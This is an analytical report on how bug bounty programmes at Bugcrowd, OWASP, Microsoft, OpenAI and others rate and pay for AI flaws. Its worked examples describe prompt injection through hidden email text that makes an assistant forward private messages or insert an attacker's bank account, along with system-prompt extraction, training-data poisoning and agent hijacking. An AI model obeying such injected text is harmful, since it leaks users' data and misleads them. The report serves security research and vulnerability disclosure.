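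The AI entries may have changed since version 1.15. Bugcrowd's *Changelogs* (2026) record a new cloud security category in version 1.17 and, in version 1.18 (March 2026), an option that suggests CVSS answers automatically.

The mailbox-number flaw from the first section matches the P3 entry for guessable numbers. The white-text email is a prompt injection, so its default is P1, even if the assistant can only write summaries and the attacker can only distort those summaries. This ranking is hard to defend, because the mailbox-number flaw exposes a stranger's mail on every attempt. Bugcrowd points out that the defaults are only a baseline, but a prompt injection report still starts two levels above the mailbox-number flaw.

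The "varies" label might suit prompt injection better. Bugcrowd chose it for leaks of personal information because they aren't equally serious, and one may involve only a single email address. The consequences of prompt injection vary at least as much.

### Looking up a rating or computing one

A researcher can look up a VRT default in a minute, before submitting the report. An AIVSS score needs 23 judgements: eleven for CVSS, ten for the factors and two for the multipliers. Several concern things an outsider usually can't see, such as how well the company logs the agent's decisions and whether it has tested its defences. OWASP lists detailed knowledge of the system's architecture as a prerequisite, so AIVSS suits a company's own staff much better than it suits an outside researcher who wants to check a rating.

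With the VRT, everyone who chooses the same category gets the same default severity rating, so disagreements are about which category applies. Researchers sometimes choose the wrong one. For example, the taxonomy once had a category for leaks of personal information from car entertainment systems. Bugcrowd found that many researchers searched for "PII" (personally identifiable information) and picked that category for reports that had nothing to do with cars. Bugcrowd renamed the category and added a general one.

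The same confusion can easily arise with AI flaws. If an injected instruction makes an agent delete files, the researcher could accurately file it as either prompt injection (P1) or excessive agency (P2).

### Rating by outcome

Outcome-based scales, such as Microsoft's and HackerOne's, start from what the attacker can achieve in a particular product. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is.

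This addresses the problem that impact depends on what the model can reach. A distorted summary can get a low rating and a stolen mailbox a high one, even if the attacker used the same hidden text for both. The rater doesn't have to decide which component is at fault or how much an agent's memory matters.

The main drawback of outcome-based scales is that their ratings are hard to compare. Suppose fifty companies build products on the same model, and the model has a weakness that lets attackers control it with hidden text. The weakness could get fifty different ratings, each correct for its own product, and the model's developer couldn't use any of them to judge how urgently to fix it. Each company also writes its own scale, so damage rated "critical" at one company may be rated "important" or "high" at another.

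The rating can also depend on how far the researcher took the attack. One researcher might show only that hidden text changes a summary, while another uses the same weakness to extract a file. The first report will probably get a lower rating unless staff investigate it further. Researchers therefore have a reason to push an attack further, which programmes may not want on live systems.

Content issues are also a problem for severity scales made for AI. A scale that covers only security outcomes can't be used to rate harmful text, and Microsoft assesses content issues separately.

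OWASP is drafting a companion to AIVSS that might recover some of the context without a separate scale for each company. It uses SSVC, the decision-tree method, to turn severity bands into decisions about what a particular organisation should fix.

### Do independent raters agree?

If raters disagree, a researcher's reward depends partly on who reads the report. The usual test of agreement is to have several people rate the same flaws separately and compare their ratings. Researchers have tested CVSS this way, with the discouraging results described earlier.

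OWASP reports no such test for AIVSS. In December 2025 it asked contributors to the project to rank the ten categories of risk that AIVSS covers. It describes the results as "an external validation signal", but the respondents had helped to develop the framework. They also didn't score any specific flaws, so the survey can't show whether two assessors would give the same flaw the same score.

The average rankings for the ten risks were close together, spanning at most 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as support for treating the risks as closely connected. But averages also bunch in the middle when respondents disagree, because high and low rankings cancel out. OWASP doesn't give the spread of individual answers, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

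Survey contributors ranked goal and instruction manipulation among the three most severe risks, but OWASP's worked example of it has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten. The mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong, because the contributors ranked a whole category, while the example is a single, fairly mild case.

That example also shows how easily raters could disagree. It is the assistant that an attacker gradually steers off its goal, and OWASP gives it 1.0 for self-modification because it updates its own goal. Under OWASP's scoring criteria, however, 1.0 is for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can change only its own instructions or settings gets 0.5. An assessor who followed the criteria strictly would probably choose 0.5, and the result would change:

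(10 − 2.1) × 0.60 × 0.97 = 4.598

2.1 + 4.598 = 6.698, which rounds to 6.7 (medium)

The published score is 7.1 (high). OWASP advises assessors to ignore small differences within a band but to act on differences that cross a boundary, such as the one between 6.8 and 7.2. Changing one of the ten factors by half a step is enough to move this score across a boundary.

AIVSS may reduce some disagreements, because the formula shrinks differences between CVSS scores. If two raters' CVSS scores for a flaw in the purchasing agent were 1.8 points apart but they agreed on everything else, their AIVSS scores would be about one point apart. A fairly cheap study could test whether this outweighs the disagreements that the twelve extra judgements introduce.

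Bugcrowd's *Defining and prioritizing AI vulnerabilities for security testing* cites hundreds of thousands of reports that the platform has validated and triaged using the VRT and a CVSS conversion tool. This shows that the system is practical on a large scale, but the reports cover all kinds of software, and their number doesn't indicate how often two people would give the same AI flaw the same priority.

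### Do higher scores mean more attacks or more damage?

To test this, researchers could score a large set of AI flaws, then track whether attackers exploited the high-scoring ones more often or caused greater losses with them. OWASP's specification includes no such results. The study of 56 attacks described earlier doesn't provide them either, because it tested older scoring systems and had no data on real attacks or losses.

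A study of whether AIVSS scores predict exploitation would have to leave out the threat multiplier, because it already reflects known exploitation. The multiplier makes little difference to the score. If attackers began using the flaw in the purchasing agent, the multiplier would rise from 0.97 to 1.00 and the score from 7.352 to 7.415, and both scores round to 7.4. OWASP defends the small gap by arguing that many attacks on agents are plain text and that AI tools can quickly turn a description into a working attack. That argument is reasonable, but with so small a gap, a company can't use the score to identify the flaws that attackers are exploiting now.

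The numbers in the formula don't come from data on attacks either. OWASP describes the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as a provisional value that the framework's designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. It also warns that a step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same difference in financial loss as a step from 9.0 to 10.0, and tells users not to average scores.

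These gaps are the best reason to call AIVSS immature. It is a useful checklist of what makes an agent dangerous, but there is little basis for treating a score of 7.4 as a measurement.

### Which scales affect pay?

OWASP suggests using AIVSS scores to approve releases, keep risk registers and support audits. It mentions unnamed organisations that have used the system over several rounds of assessment, but it doesn't connect the scores to rewards. It warns that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable, even though their bands have the same names and boundaries. A programme that put AIVSS scores into a CVSS reward table would unintentionally pay more for many agent flaws. At HackerOne's usual minimums, the reward for the purchasing agent's flaw would be $750 with its CVSS score and $2,000 with its AIVSS score.

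The VRT is more closely tied to pay because it is part of a platform that companies use to run bounty programmes. An earlier edition (Bugcrowd, 2021) refers readers to a guide called "What's A Bug Worth" for more on severity ratings and the value of a bug. If a programme paid strictly by default priority, any valid prompt injection would earn as much as remote code execution, so a company with a simple chatbot would have good reason to override the default.

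HackerOne ties its recommended minimum rewards to severity bands based on outcomes. The lack of comparability between programmes matters less here, because a company that pays for flaws in its own products only needs its own ratings to be consistent. It matters more to researchers, who can't tell from a "critical" rating which programme will pay more for the same work.

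## How does Microsoft rate and price flaws in Copilot?

Microsoft gives each Copilot flaw a severity level, then looks up a reward that also depends on the type of flaw and whether the report is complete. In late November 2026, for the consumer version of Copilot, it offered $8,000 for a critical prompt injection, an AI-specific flaw, and $30,000 for a critical code injection, a classic flaw. Two years earlier, the prompt injection could have earned up to $30,000.

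### Prompt injection is rated by its effect and by clicks

Microsoft uses two bug bars for Copilot, one for online services in general and one for AI systems. The AI bug bar puts prompt injection in a category called inference manipulation, which covers attacks that change a model's response without changing the model. The same category includes input perturbation, in which an attacker slightly alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model produces an incorrect output.

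Microsoft rates both attacks by what they do to other users. It rates the flaw critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. It rates the flaw important if the victim has to click at least once. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls the result a content-related issue and gives it no severity level.

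The table applies these rules to three versions of the email with hidden white text.

| What the hidden text does | What the victim must do | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the assistant forward private messages | Nothing | Critical |
| Makes the assistant show a link that carries the messages away | Click the link | Important |
| Makes the assistant write a misleading summary | Nothing | Content-related issue, no severity |

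The first row is based on the assumption that asking for a summary doesn't count as a click. Microsoft's score for EchoLeak supports this, because Microsoft rated the attack as needing no user interaction even though an employee had to ask Copilot a question.

Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is, but it publishes no scale for this. An injection that works one time in twenty might get a lower rating than one that always works, but a researcher can't predict how much lower.

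The last row of the table can cover serious harm. Suppose the hidden text makes the assistant put the attacker's bank account number in its summary of an invoice, and the customer pays the attacker. The attacker has taken no data, and the assistant has only written a summary. Read literally, the bug bar classes this as a content-related issue, although it would count as a loss of integrity under CVSS.

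### Inference attacks are rated by the data they expose

The AI bug bar's second category, inferential information disclosure, covers attacks that work out hidden information from a model's answers. Severity depends on how confidential the information is, and Microsoft sorts it into four classes taken from its bug bar for online services. Highly confidential data includes payment details and customer data. Confidential data includes secret source code and business account data. General data is business information that isn't meant for the public, such as a postcode with no person attached to it. The fourth class is public data.

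| What the attacker learns | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A property of the whole training set, such as the share of records in a sensitive group | Moderate | Low | Low |
| An unknown detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
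| Another user's input to the model | Important | Low | Low |
| Enough about the model to build a working copy | Critical | Important | Low |

These attacks usually produce guesses, so Microsoft counts them only if the attacker can reach sufficient confidence or accuracy. It doesn't publish a threshold.

Only copying the model can be rated critical. A flaw that lets an attacker reconstruct a customer's record from the training data is rated important at most. Yet under the bug bar for online services, a missing access check that exposes another customer's sensitive data is critical. The same data may be exposed in both cases, although the model makes it harder for the attacker to get in the first.

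The two AI categories also overlap. If an attacker makes Copilot reveal what another user typed, without that user clicking anything, Microsoft's staff could classify this as extraction of another user's input (important) or as a prompt injection that takes another user's data (critical). The choice affects the reward, because severity determines which column of the price table applies.

The levels above come from a version of the bug bar that had a third category, model manipulation. It covered attacks on training, such as adding poisoned records that give the model a hidden trigger. Microsoft rated these flaws critical if the model served other users and low if it served only the attacker. In September 2025 Microsoft removed the category from the Copilot reward table to match the AI bug bar, so it had presumably dropped the category from the bug bar too.

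Microsoft's AI bug bar has never covered conventional security flaws in the systems around a model. Microsoft treats the theft of a model's weights from a badly configured storage account as ordinary information disclosure, and direct changes to stored weights as tampering.

### How the AI bug bar developed

Microsoft classified attacks on machine learning years before it released Copilot. In November 2019, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues published a supplement to the bug bar that the company's developers used. The supplement was meant for triage, but it did not assign severity levels to the nine threats it described. These included poisoned training data, stolen models and a stop sign lit so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it, but not prompt injection.

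The AI bug bar followed in August 2023, when Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced the three categories and explained the reasoning behind them. Microsoft first used the term "command injection" to make clear that getting text into a prompt is not a vulnerability by itself. An instruction that made the model do a completely different task counted, whether it was hidden in text or in an image, but irrelevant text didn't.

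Two of the 2023 rules have since changed. In 2023 Microsoft rated a manipulated response as more severe if another user saw it or if it affected a decision about another user. The summary with the wrong account number would have met that test. The current bug bar requires the attacker to take data or perform privileged actions, so Microsoft now treats some attacks on other people as content issues rather than security flaws.

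Microsoft also changed how it treats extraction of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that the model reads along with the user's messages. In 2023 it listed extraction as a vulnerability type and said the severity depended on how confidential the prompt was. When the bounty programme opened that October, the list of flaws reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities* included revealing Bing's "internal workings and prompts". Microsoft later ruled prompt extraction out of scope, whatever the prompt contained.

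This rule is reasonable if developers keep secrets out of system prompts. A working password in a system prompt would be a serious problem, but a researcher would do better to report what the password gives access to than the fact that the model revealed it.

### Rewards for each type of flaw

The April 2026 version of the Copilot bounty page listed 14 types of flaw. The table gives Microsoft's rewards for the best reports. Low-severity flaws did not qualify for a reward.

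| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection; unsafe handling of incoming data objects (deserialization) | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Authentication; access control; SQL or command injection; tricking a server into making requests | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Cross-site scripting and four other web flaws | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
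| Inference manipulation; inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Both AI-specific types were in the lowest price group, along with cross-site scripting. The top rewards for critical code injection, information disclosure and inference manipulation were the same in late November 2026.

Severity alone therefore explains little of the difference in price, because Microsoft rates the two flaws by their effects and then prices them by how they work. The mailbox-number flaw exposes a stranger's private data, so if someone found it in Copilot, it would probably count as critical improper access control, for which the April reward was $20,000. The hidden-text email could expose the same mail and also be critical, but as inference manipulation it would earn $8,000.

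Awards for inference attacks also look low by the same comparison. Under the April table, a researcher could earn at most $8,000 for showing how to copy a highly confidential model through its answers, and at most $4,000 for reconstructing a customer's record from training data.

### An incomplete report earns a tenth

For years, Microsoft paid according to the quality of the report, which it graded as low, medium or high. A low-quality report let staff reproduce the flaw but lacked a reliable demonstration. A medium-quality report included a reliable demonstration with no unnecessary steps. A high-quality report also correctly explained how the attack worked and, as far as possible, what caused the flaw.

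Microsoft replaced the grades with a single test of whether the report is complete, which it introduced across its bounty programmes. The change applies to reports submitted from 8 a.m. Pacific time on 20 October 2026. An incomplete Copilot report now earns one tenth of the full reward.

| Critical flaw in consumer Copilot | High, medium and low quality, April 2026 | Complete, November 2026 | Incomplete, November 2026 |
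|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000, $20,000, $10,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000, $8,000, $4,000 | $12,000 | $1,200 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000, $5,000, $2,000 | $8,000 | $800 |

Before the change, a medium-quality report of a critical prompt injection earned $5,000. It would now earn either $8,000 or $800. Low-quality reports earn less than before unless they meet the new standard, which seems unlikely for most of them.

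Microsoft had earlier tried a smaller reduction for incomplete reports in its programme for .NET, a set of tools for building software. An incomplete report of a critical flaw could earn up to $20,000 there, according to SecurityWeek, which is half the top reward of $40,000, whereas the reduction for Copilot is nine tenths.

The penalty may affect prompt injection most. The old rules required a demonstration that reproduced the flaw "reliably within a reasonable period of time", and an injection that works 5% of the time would probably not meet that standard. If the new test also requires reliable reproduction, a researcher would need to automate many attempts and report the success rate. Microsoft has prohibited automated testing that generates significant traffic, which would limit the number of attempts.

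### How the price of AI-specific flaws fell

Microsoft opened its AI bounty programme in October 2023 with rewards of up to $15,000. The programme first covered the AI features in the Bing search engine, which Copilot replaced in April 2024. The table that MSPoweruser reproduced had only the three AI-specific categories. In each, a critical flaw earned $15,000, $10,000 or $6,000 depending on the quality of the report, and an important flaw earned $6,000, $3,000 or $2,000.

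On 19 November 2024 Microsoft doubled all these sums. Microsoft's *Securing AI and Cloud with the Zero Day Quest* (2024) presented the increase as part of a new hacking contest and a way to advance AI security. The increase was apparently meant to outlast the contest, since heise online's *Microsoft AI and Cloud* described it as permanent.

The table below follows the best reward for a critical flaw in the inference manipulation category.

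| Date | Best reward | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $15,000 | Opened the programme with three AI-specific types |
| November 2024 | $30,000 | Doubled all rewards |
| January 2025 | Not known | Added new types to the table |
| February 2025 | Not known | Began paying for moderate flaws |
| May 2025 | Not known | Revised the reward table without saying how |
| September 2025 | Not known | Removed model manipulation |
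| April 2026 | $8,000 | Updated the instructions for getting started |
| November 2026 | $8,000 | Had replaced quality grades with the completeness test |

Microsoft said in *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* that even moderate flaws could have "significant implications" for security and reliability, and offered up to $5,000 for them. eWeek gives two AI-specific examples of moderate flaws: one that lets someone work out whether a certain record was in the training data, and one that lets them work out what share of the records belongs to a sensitive group. Microsoft also started using the bug bar for online services to assess Copilot flaws by the same standards as flaws in its other services.

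Microsoft cut its rewards for AI-specific flaws sometime between its late 2024 reward table and its April 2026 one. The exact date and Microsoft's reason are not known. Its revision history lists no change to the reward table after September 2025, so the cut probably came between January and September of that year.

Press reports from February 2025 narrow this down only slightly. Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* named code injection and model manipulation as examples of the best-paid flaws. It didn't name inference manipulation, which is consistent with an early cut in rewards but doesn't establish one, because the list gave only examples. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Expands Copilot Bug Bounty Program, Increases Payouts* reported that the programme's maximum was still $30,000. This doesn't show whether there was an early cut either, because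 the maximum stayed at $30,000 even after rewards for AI-specific flaws fell.

Microsoft certainly changed other parts of the table after February 2025. ITPro's *Microsoft is increasing payouts for its Copilot bug bounty program* gave $1,000 as the lowest reward for an important flaw, while the April 2026 minimum was $1,250. Techzine counted 14 types of flaw in February 2025, including model manipulation but not ordinary information disclosure. The April 2026 table also had 14, but Microsoft had added information disclosure and dropped model manipulation. The unexplained May revision is the most obvious time for Microsoft to have changed the rewards, and perhaps to have cut the rewards for AI-specific flaws.

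The reduction, whenever it took effect, more than reversed the doubling. In 2026 Microsoft offered $8,000 for the best report of a critical prompt injection, little more than half the original $15,000.

### Pricing one prompt injection

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text can make the consumer version of Copilot send a stranger's data to an attacker without that person clicking anything. Microsoft's rules forbid testing this on a stranger, so the researcher opens two test accounts, plants the text where Copilot will read it while serving the first, and shows that the first account's data reaches the second. The report must describe how the attack reaches Copilot and include the conversation's ID, which the researcher gets by typing "/id" into the chat.

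The table assumes that Microsoft rates the flaw critical each time and that the report meets the highest standard then in force.

| Category | December 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | $30,000 | $8,000 |
| Information disclosure | Not in the table | $12,000 |

Microsoft now pays 73% less for the flaw if it treats it as inference manipulation, and 60% less if it treats it as information disclosure. In December 2024, even a low-quality report would have earned $12,000. A complete report now earns that much only if the flaw is treated as information disclosure, and an incomplete one earns $800 or $1,200.

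A prompt injection that exposes another user's data could reasonably be classed as either inference manipulation or information disclosure. The AI bug bar lists prompt injection under inference manipulation, and its description of a critical injection includes taking another user's data. But a researcher could argue that the attack is information disclosure because it reveals the data itself. Microsoft used this criterion in 2023 to separate ordinary information disclosure from inferential information disclosure, in which an attacker only deduces something about the data. The bug bar for online services doesn't settle the question, because it has no entry for information disclosure.

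If the same attack needed one click, it would be rated important. The top reward would have been $12,000 in December 2024. In the April 2026 table, the reward would have been $4,000 as inference manipulation or $6,000 as information disclosure, in each case half the reward for the attack without a click.

### The highest reward and Microsoft's discretion

When a report qualifies for several rewards, whether under one bounty programme or two, Microsoft pays only the highest. If it accepted the hidden-text attack in both categories, the researcher would get $12,000, not the combined $20,000.

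This rule favours researchers who can show that an AI-specific flaw leads to a more serious conventional one. If hidden text made Copilot run an attacker's program on a Microsoft server, the report might qualify as code injection and earn $30,000. However, researchers may not do more than is needed to demonstrate a flaw. For example, Microsoft says a researcher may show that a database flaw gives administrator access, but may not use that access to run system commands.

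The highest-reward rule helps only if Microsoft agrees that a flaw belongs in the better-paid category, and the published terms don't require staff to consider every category that might fit. Microsoft can pay more than the table lists if the severity, the impact and the report justify it, and can reject a report that it judges to fall under one of the exclusions.

Several exclusions in the April 2026 version bear directly on AI flaws:

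- prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker
- a model that only pretends to run code it has been given
- attempts to extract the system prompt
- flaws in OpenAI's models, which Microsoft tells researchers to report to OpenAI
- kinds of flaw for which Microsoft is already working on a broad defence

The fourth exclusion again raises the question of which component is at fault. If a prompt injection leaks data through Copilot, the researcher has a strong argument that the flaw is in Copilot. A weakness that appears in the model without Microsoft's tools around it would be harder to attribute.

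The last exclusion could be even broader. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a company could reasonably say at almost any time that it was investigating a general defence. Microsoft doesn't apply the exclusion to all prompt injection, since the category is still in the reward table, but a researcher who finds a new variation on a known technique can't be sure it will qualify.

If several people report the same flaw, Microsoft pays the first. It may also pay a later reporter for information Microsoft didn't already have.

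A report excluded from the Copilot programme may still earn a reward under Microsoft's Standard Award Policy, which applies outside the individual programmes. Microsoft accepts reports of content-related issues through the same portal, under the heading "AI derived harm", but doesn't pay for them in the Copilot programme.

### Zero Day Quest

Microsoft sometimes pays more than its normal rates during Zero Day Quest, a contest for flaws in its cloud and AI products. The first contest began on 19 November 2024 and had $4 million available. Anyone could enter the opening stage, which ran until 19 January 2025. The second stage, from 3 March to 3 April 2025, was for invited researchers only.

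During the invited stage, Microsoft doubled the reward for Copilot prompt injections that took a user's data without any action by the user. It also doubled rewards for remote code execution in Copilot, leaks of sensitive data from one customer or identity to another, confused-deputy attacks that bypassed authentication, and ways to bypass multifactor authentication (a login that needs more than a password). Rewards for other Copilot flaws rose by 50%. Only flaws rated critical or important qualified for either increase.

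The value of that offer depends on the normal reward in March 2025, which is now hard for anyone outside Microsoft to establish. If it was still $30,000, a critical zero-click injection would have earned up to $60,000. If Microsoft had already cut it to $8,000, the doubled reward would have been $16,000, about the same as the ordinary reward when the programme opened in 2023.

Microsoft also set a separate Copilot challenge, offering $50,000 to the first invited researcher who could read a named user's conversation history from an ordinary test account. The prize didn't depend on how the researcher got in, so a broken access check would have earned as much as a prompt injection. Comparable challenges for the business products SharePoint Online and Exchange Online paid up to $100,000 for reaching a particular document or email from outside the organisation.

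Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) reports more than 600 submissions and over $1.6 million in rewards across the two stages, about 40% of the money available. The total combines cloud and AI products, so it doesn't show how much went to AI-specific flaws.

The second contest opened on 4 August 2025. Its first stage was again open to anyone, lasted two months, and covered Copilot and four groups of business and cloud products (Microsoft, 2025). SecurityWeek reported a 50% increase in rewards for critical flaws and certain high-impact scenarios. That increase would have raised the normal $8,000 reward for a critical prompt injection to $12,000.

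For the invited stage in spring 2026, Microsoft planned to select up to 45 people based on their earlier reports. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest*, the contest paid $2.3 million from a $5 million pool across 700 submissions. Researchers found about 80 high-impact flaws in cloud and AI services. The findings Microsoft described included weaknesses in identity controls and in the separation between customers, which are classic security problems even in an AI service.

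### Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio

The consumer programme doesn't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant that had the EchoLeak flaw. Microsoft ran a separate programme for it from 17 February to 18 March 2026, as part of its Zero Day Quest contest. Only invited researchers could earn rewards. The programme covered the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams, SharePoint and several other products, but excluded flaws in agents that customers had designed or built insecurely.

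It paid the same $8,000 for a critical prompt injection and for ordinary information disclosure, so a researcher had nothing to gain by arguing that a flaw belonged in the second category. The consumer programme paid $12,000 for information disclosure. Moderate flaws earned nothing. A flaw like EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored 9.3, would therefore have had a list price of $8,000, though Microsoft had the discretion to pay more.

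Outside the contest, researchers can also seek bounties for critical flaws under a policy called "In scope by default", which Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) introduced in December 2025. TechRadar's *Microsoft will expand bug bounties* reports that the policy makes critical flaws in all of the company's products and services eligible, including those with no bounty programme. The policy covers all kinds of software, and ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* puts rewards for flaws that would not previously have qualified at more than $800,000.

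Microsoft's prices are very different in its programme for Dynamics 365, a set of business applications, and Power Platform, a set of tools for building them. The programme includes Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own AI agents. In April 2025 Microsoft added rewards of up to $30,000 for AI flaws in this programme, as TechRadar's *Microsoft is paying out some huge rewards for spotting AI security issues* (2025) reported. This price has not fallen, unlike the consumer one.

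| Critical flaw, best report | Consumer Copilot, November 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot event, early 2026 | Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Code injection | $30,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

In this programme Microsoft pays 50% more for a critical AI-specific flaw than for critical code injection, whereas its consumer Copilot programme pays more for critical code injection. A prompt injection rated important earns $20,000, five times the April price in the consumer programme.

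The gap can be wider, because Microsoft doubles the reward for a critical flaw that lets one customer organisation reach another's data. The programme's stated maximum is $60,000. Only AI-specific flaws can reach that sum by doubling, because the highest reward for a classic flaw is $20,000. A prompt injection in Copilot Studio that leaked data between companies could apparently earn $60,000, seven and a half times the normal consumer price.

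Microsoft also applies the completeness test to Copilot reports, which has reduced the lowest payments. An incomplete report of a critical AI-specific flaw now earns $3,000, whereas a low-quality report earned $12,000 under the version Microsoft used in early 2026.

Microsoft hasn't explained why it offers so much more for the same category of flaw in one programme than in another. A company's records are usually more valuable to an attacker than one person's chats, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Microsoft 365 Copilot also reads business mail and documents, and Microsoft offered only $8,000 for a critical prompt injection there.

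## How do OpenAI, Google and Adobe price AI flaws?

Suppose hidden text in a document makes an AI assistant send its user's private files to a stranger, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft would pay up to $8,000 or $12,000 for this AI-specific flaw in consumer Copilot, depending on the category it chose. OpenAI would pay up to $7,500 if it treated the report as a safety problem, but up to $30,000 before bonuses if it treated it as a critical security flaw. Google would pay up to $15,000 or $20,000 before bonuses, and Adobe would pay up to $15,000.

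OpenAI first assigns each report to one of its two programmes. Google considers the type of harm and the importance of the product, and Adobe has a separate reward tier for flaws in its AI features.

### OpenAI's security programme

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened its Security Bug Bounty in April 2023. The programme covers the company's products and infrastructure, including classic flaws in an AI product. A researcher who found the mailbox-number flaw in ChatGPT would report it to this programme, because OpenAI wants the programme to handle any issue that lets users reach data or features beyond their permissions.

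In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). It changed its rewards again in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base limit for exceptional critical flaws is still $100,000, so the increase applied to more ordinary findings. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

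Bonuses can raise the total for an exceptional flaw to $172,000. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report and pays larger bonuses to researchers in the higher tiers of its five-tier loyalty scheme. It also plans short campaigns that pay extra for testing newly launched features.

The new ranges apply to reports that were still waiting for a decision. OpenAI also makes up any difference for reports it paid for in the 30 days before the announcement.

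### The Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March 2026. The programme accepts problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). The first problem on its list is agent hijacking, in which an attacker's text must take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information.

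Besides prompt injection, the programme covers OpenAI agents that perform forbidden actions at scale on the company's website, model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum reward of $7,500. To earn it, a researcher must submit a consistently reproducible, high-severity problem with clear recommended steps or mitigations. The last requirement is hard to meet for prompt injection because nobody has a complete fix. A researcher could still recommend a narrower mitigation, such as making the agent ask before it sends a file to a new address.

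The limit for the Safety Bug Bounty is probably still $7,500, because Pogorelec does not mention it and describes the November 2026 increase as a rise in security bounties.

A hijacked agent doesn't fit OpenAI's description of its safety programme well. An attack that leaks a user's files is a vulnerability by the usual definition, and it gives the attacker data they don't have permission to access. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes "depending on scope and ownership", and a move to the security programme could quadruple the maximum reward for a critical flaw. But OpenAI's safety programme rules explicitly include this kind of attack, so researchers should expect to be paid at the safety programme's rates.

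### Why an attack must work half the time

In its announcement, OpenAI requires hijacking attacks that use third-party prompt injection to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. It does not apply this threshold to the programme's other categories.

The main argument for a threshold is that unreliable attacks take a lot of work to check. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reports that Google staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. After a failed attempt, they couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the attack worked about once in a hundred tries and they should keep going.

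The number of attempts staff need rises quickly as the attack's success rate falls. The table shows how many independent attempts would give them a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

| Success rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

With a 50% threshold, staff can stop testing after about five failures and still rarely reject a valid report. If they accepted attacks that work 1% of the time, they would need hundreds of attempts to dismiss each false report with similar confidence.

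*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold "far too high of a burden" because a rare success can still do great harm. It suggests that one demonstrated success might be enough, and gives the example of a terrorist group that needs only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. The example doesn't fit this rule well, because OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the programme.

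The objection is stronger for hijacked agents. Suppose one attack works 60% of the time but needs a web page that only 100 agents will ever visit, so it would hijack about 60 of them. Another works only 5% of the time but can be emailed to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail, so it would hijack about 500. Only the first attack meets the threshold. The number of victims depends on both reach and reliability, but a fixed success rate measures only reliability.

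A partial fix could also make a flaw ineligible while leaving it harmful. If a new filter cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, later reports of the attack would fail the test.

OpenAI's detailed rules, as quoted in the essay, require problems to be "consistently reproducible" but also allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact, if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. A researcher could easily show this with logs of 20 successes in 400 attempts. It is unclear whether OpenAI would apply this exception to a hijacking attack that succeeds less than 50% of the time.

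The number of attempts also matters near the threshold, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify one. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten attempts, which would make it look eligible. An attack with a true success rate of 60% has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times, which would make it look ineligible. With 100 attempts, the chance of each error falls below 3%.

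### What OpenAI has paid

The Safety Bug Bounty has paid for very few reports. Quinn, a journalist who covered its launch, reported two rewards, averaging $500. By mid-2026 there had been six, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, and the average for the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. If the four later rewards were all $250, the programme had paid about $2,000 in total.

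According to the essay, the programme started in July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. Some of the rewards may therefore date from before the announcement, when few researchers knew about the programme.

The author considers three explanations for the low count: OpenAI's products may already be robust, too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The author thinks the first is most likely, but outsiders can't tell which is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and rejects. The 50% rule could also have kept the count down by discouraging researchers from submitting less reliable attacks.

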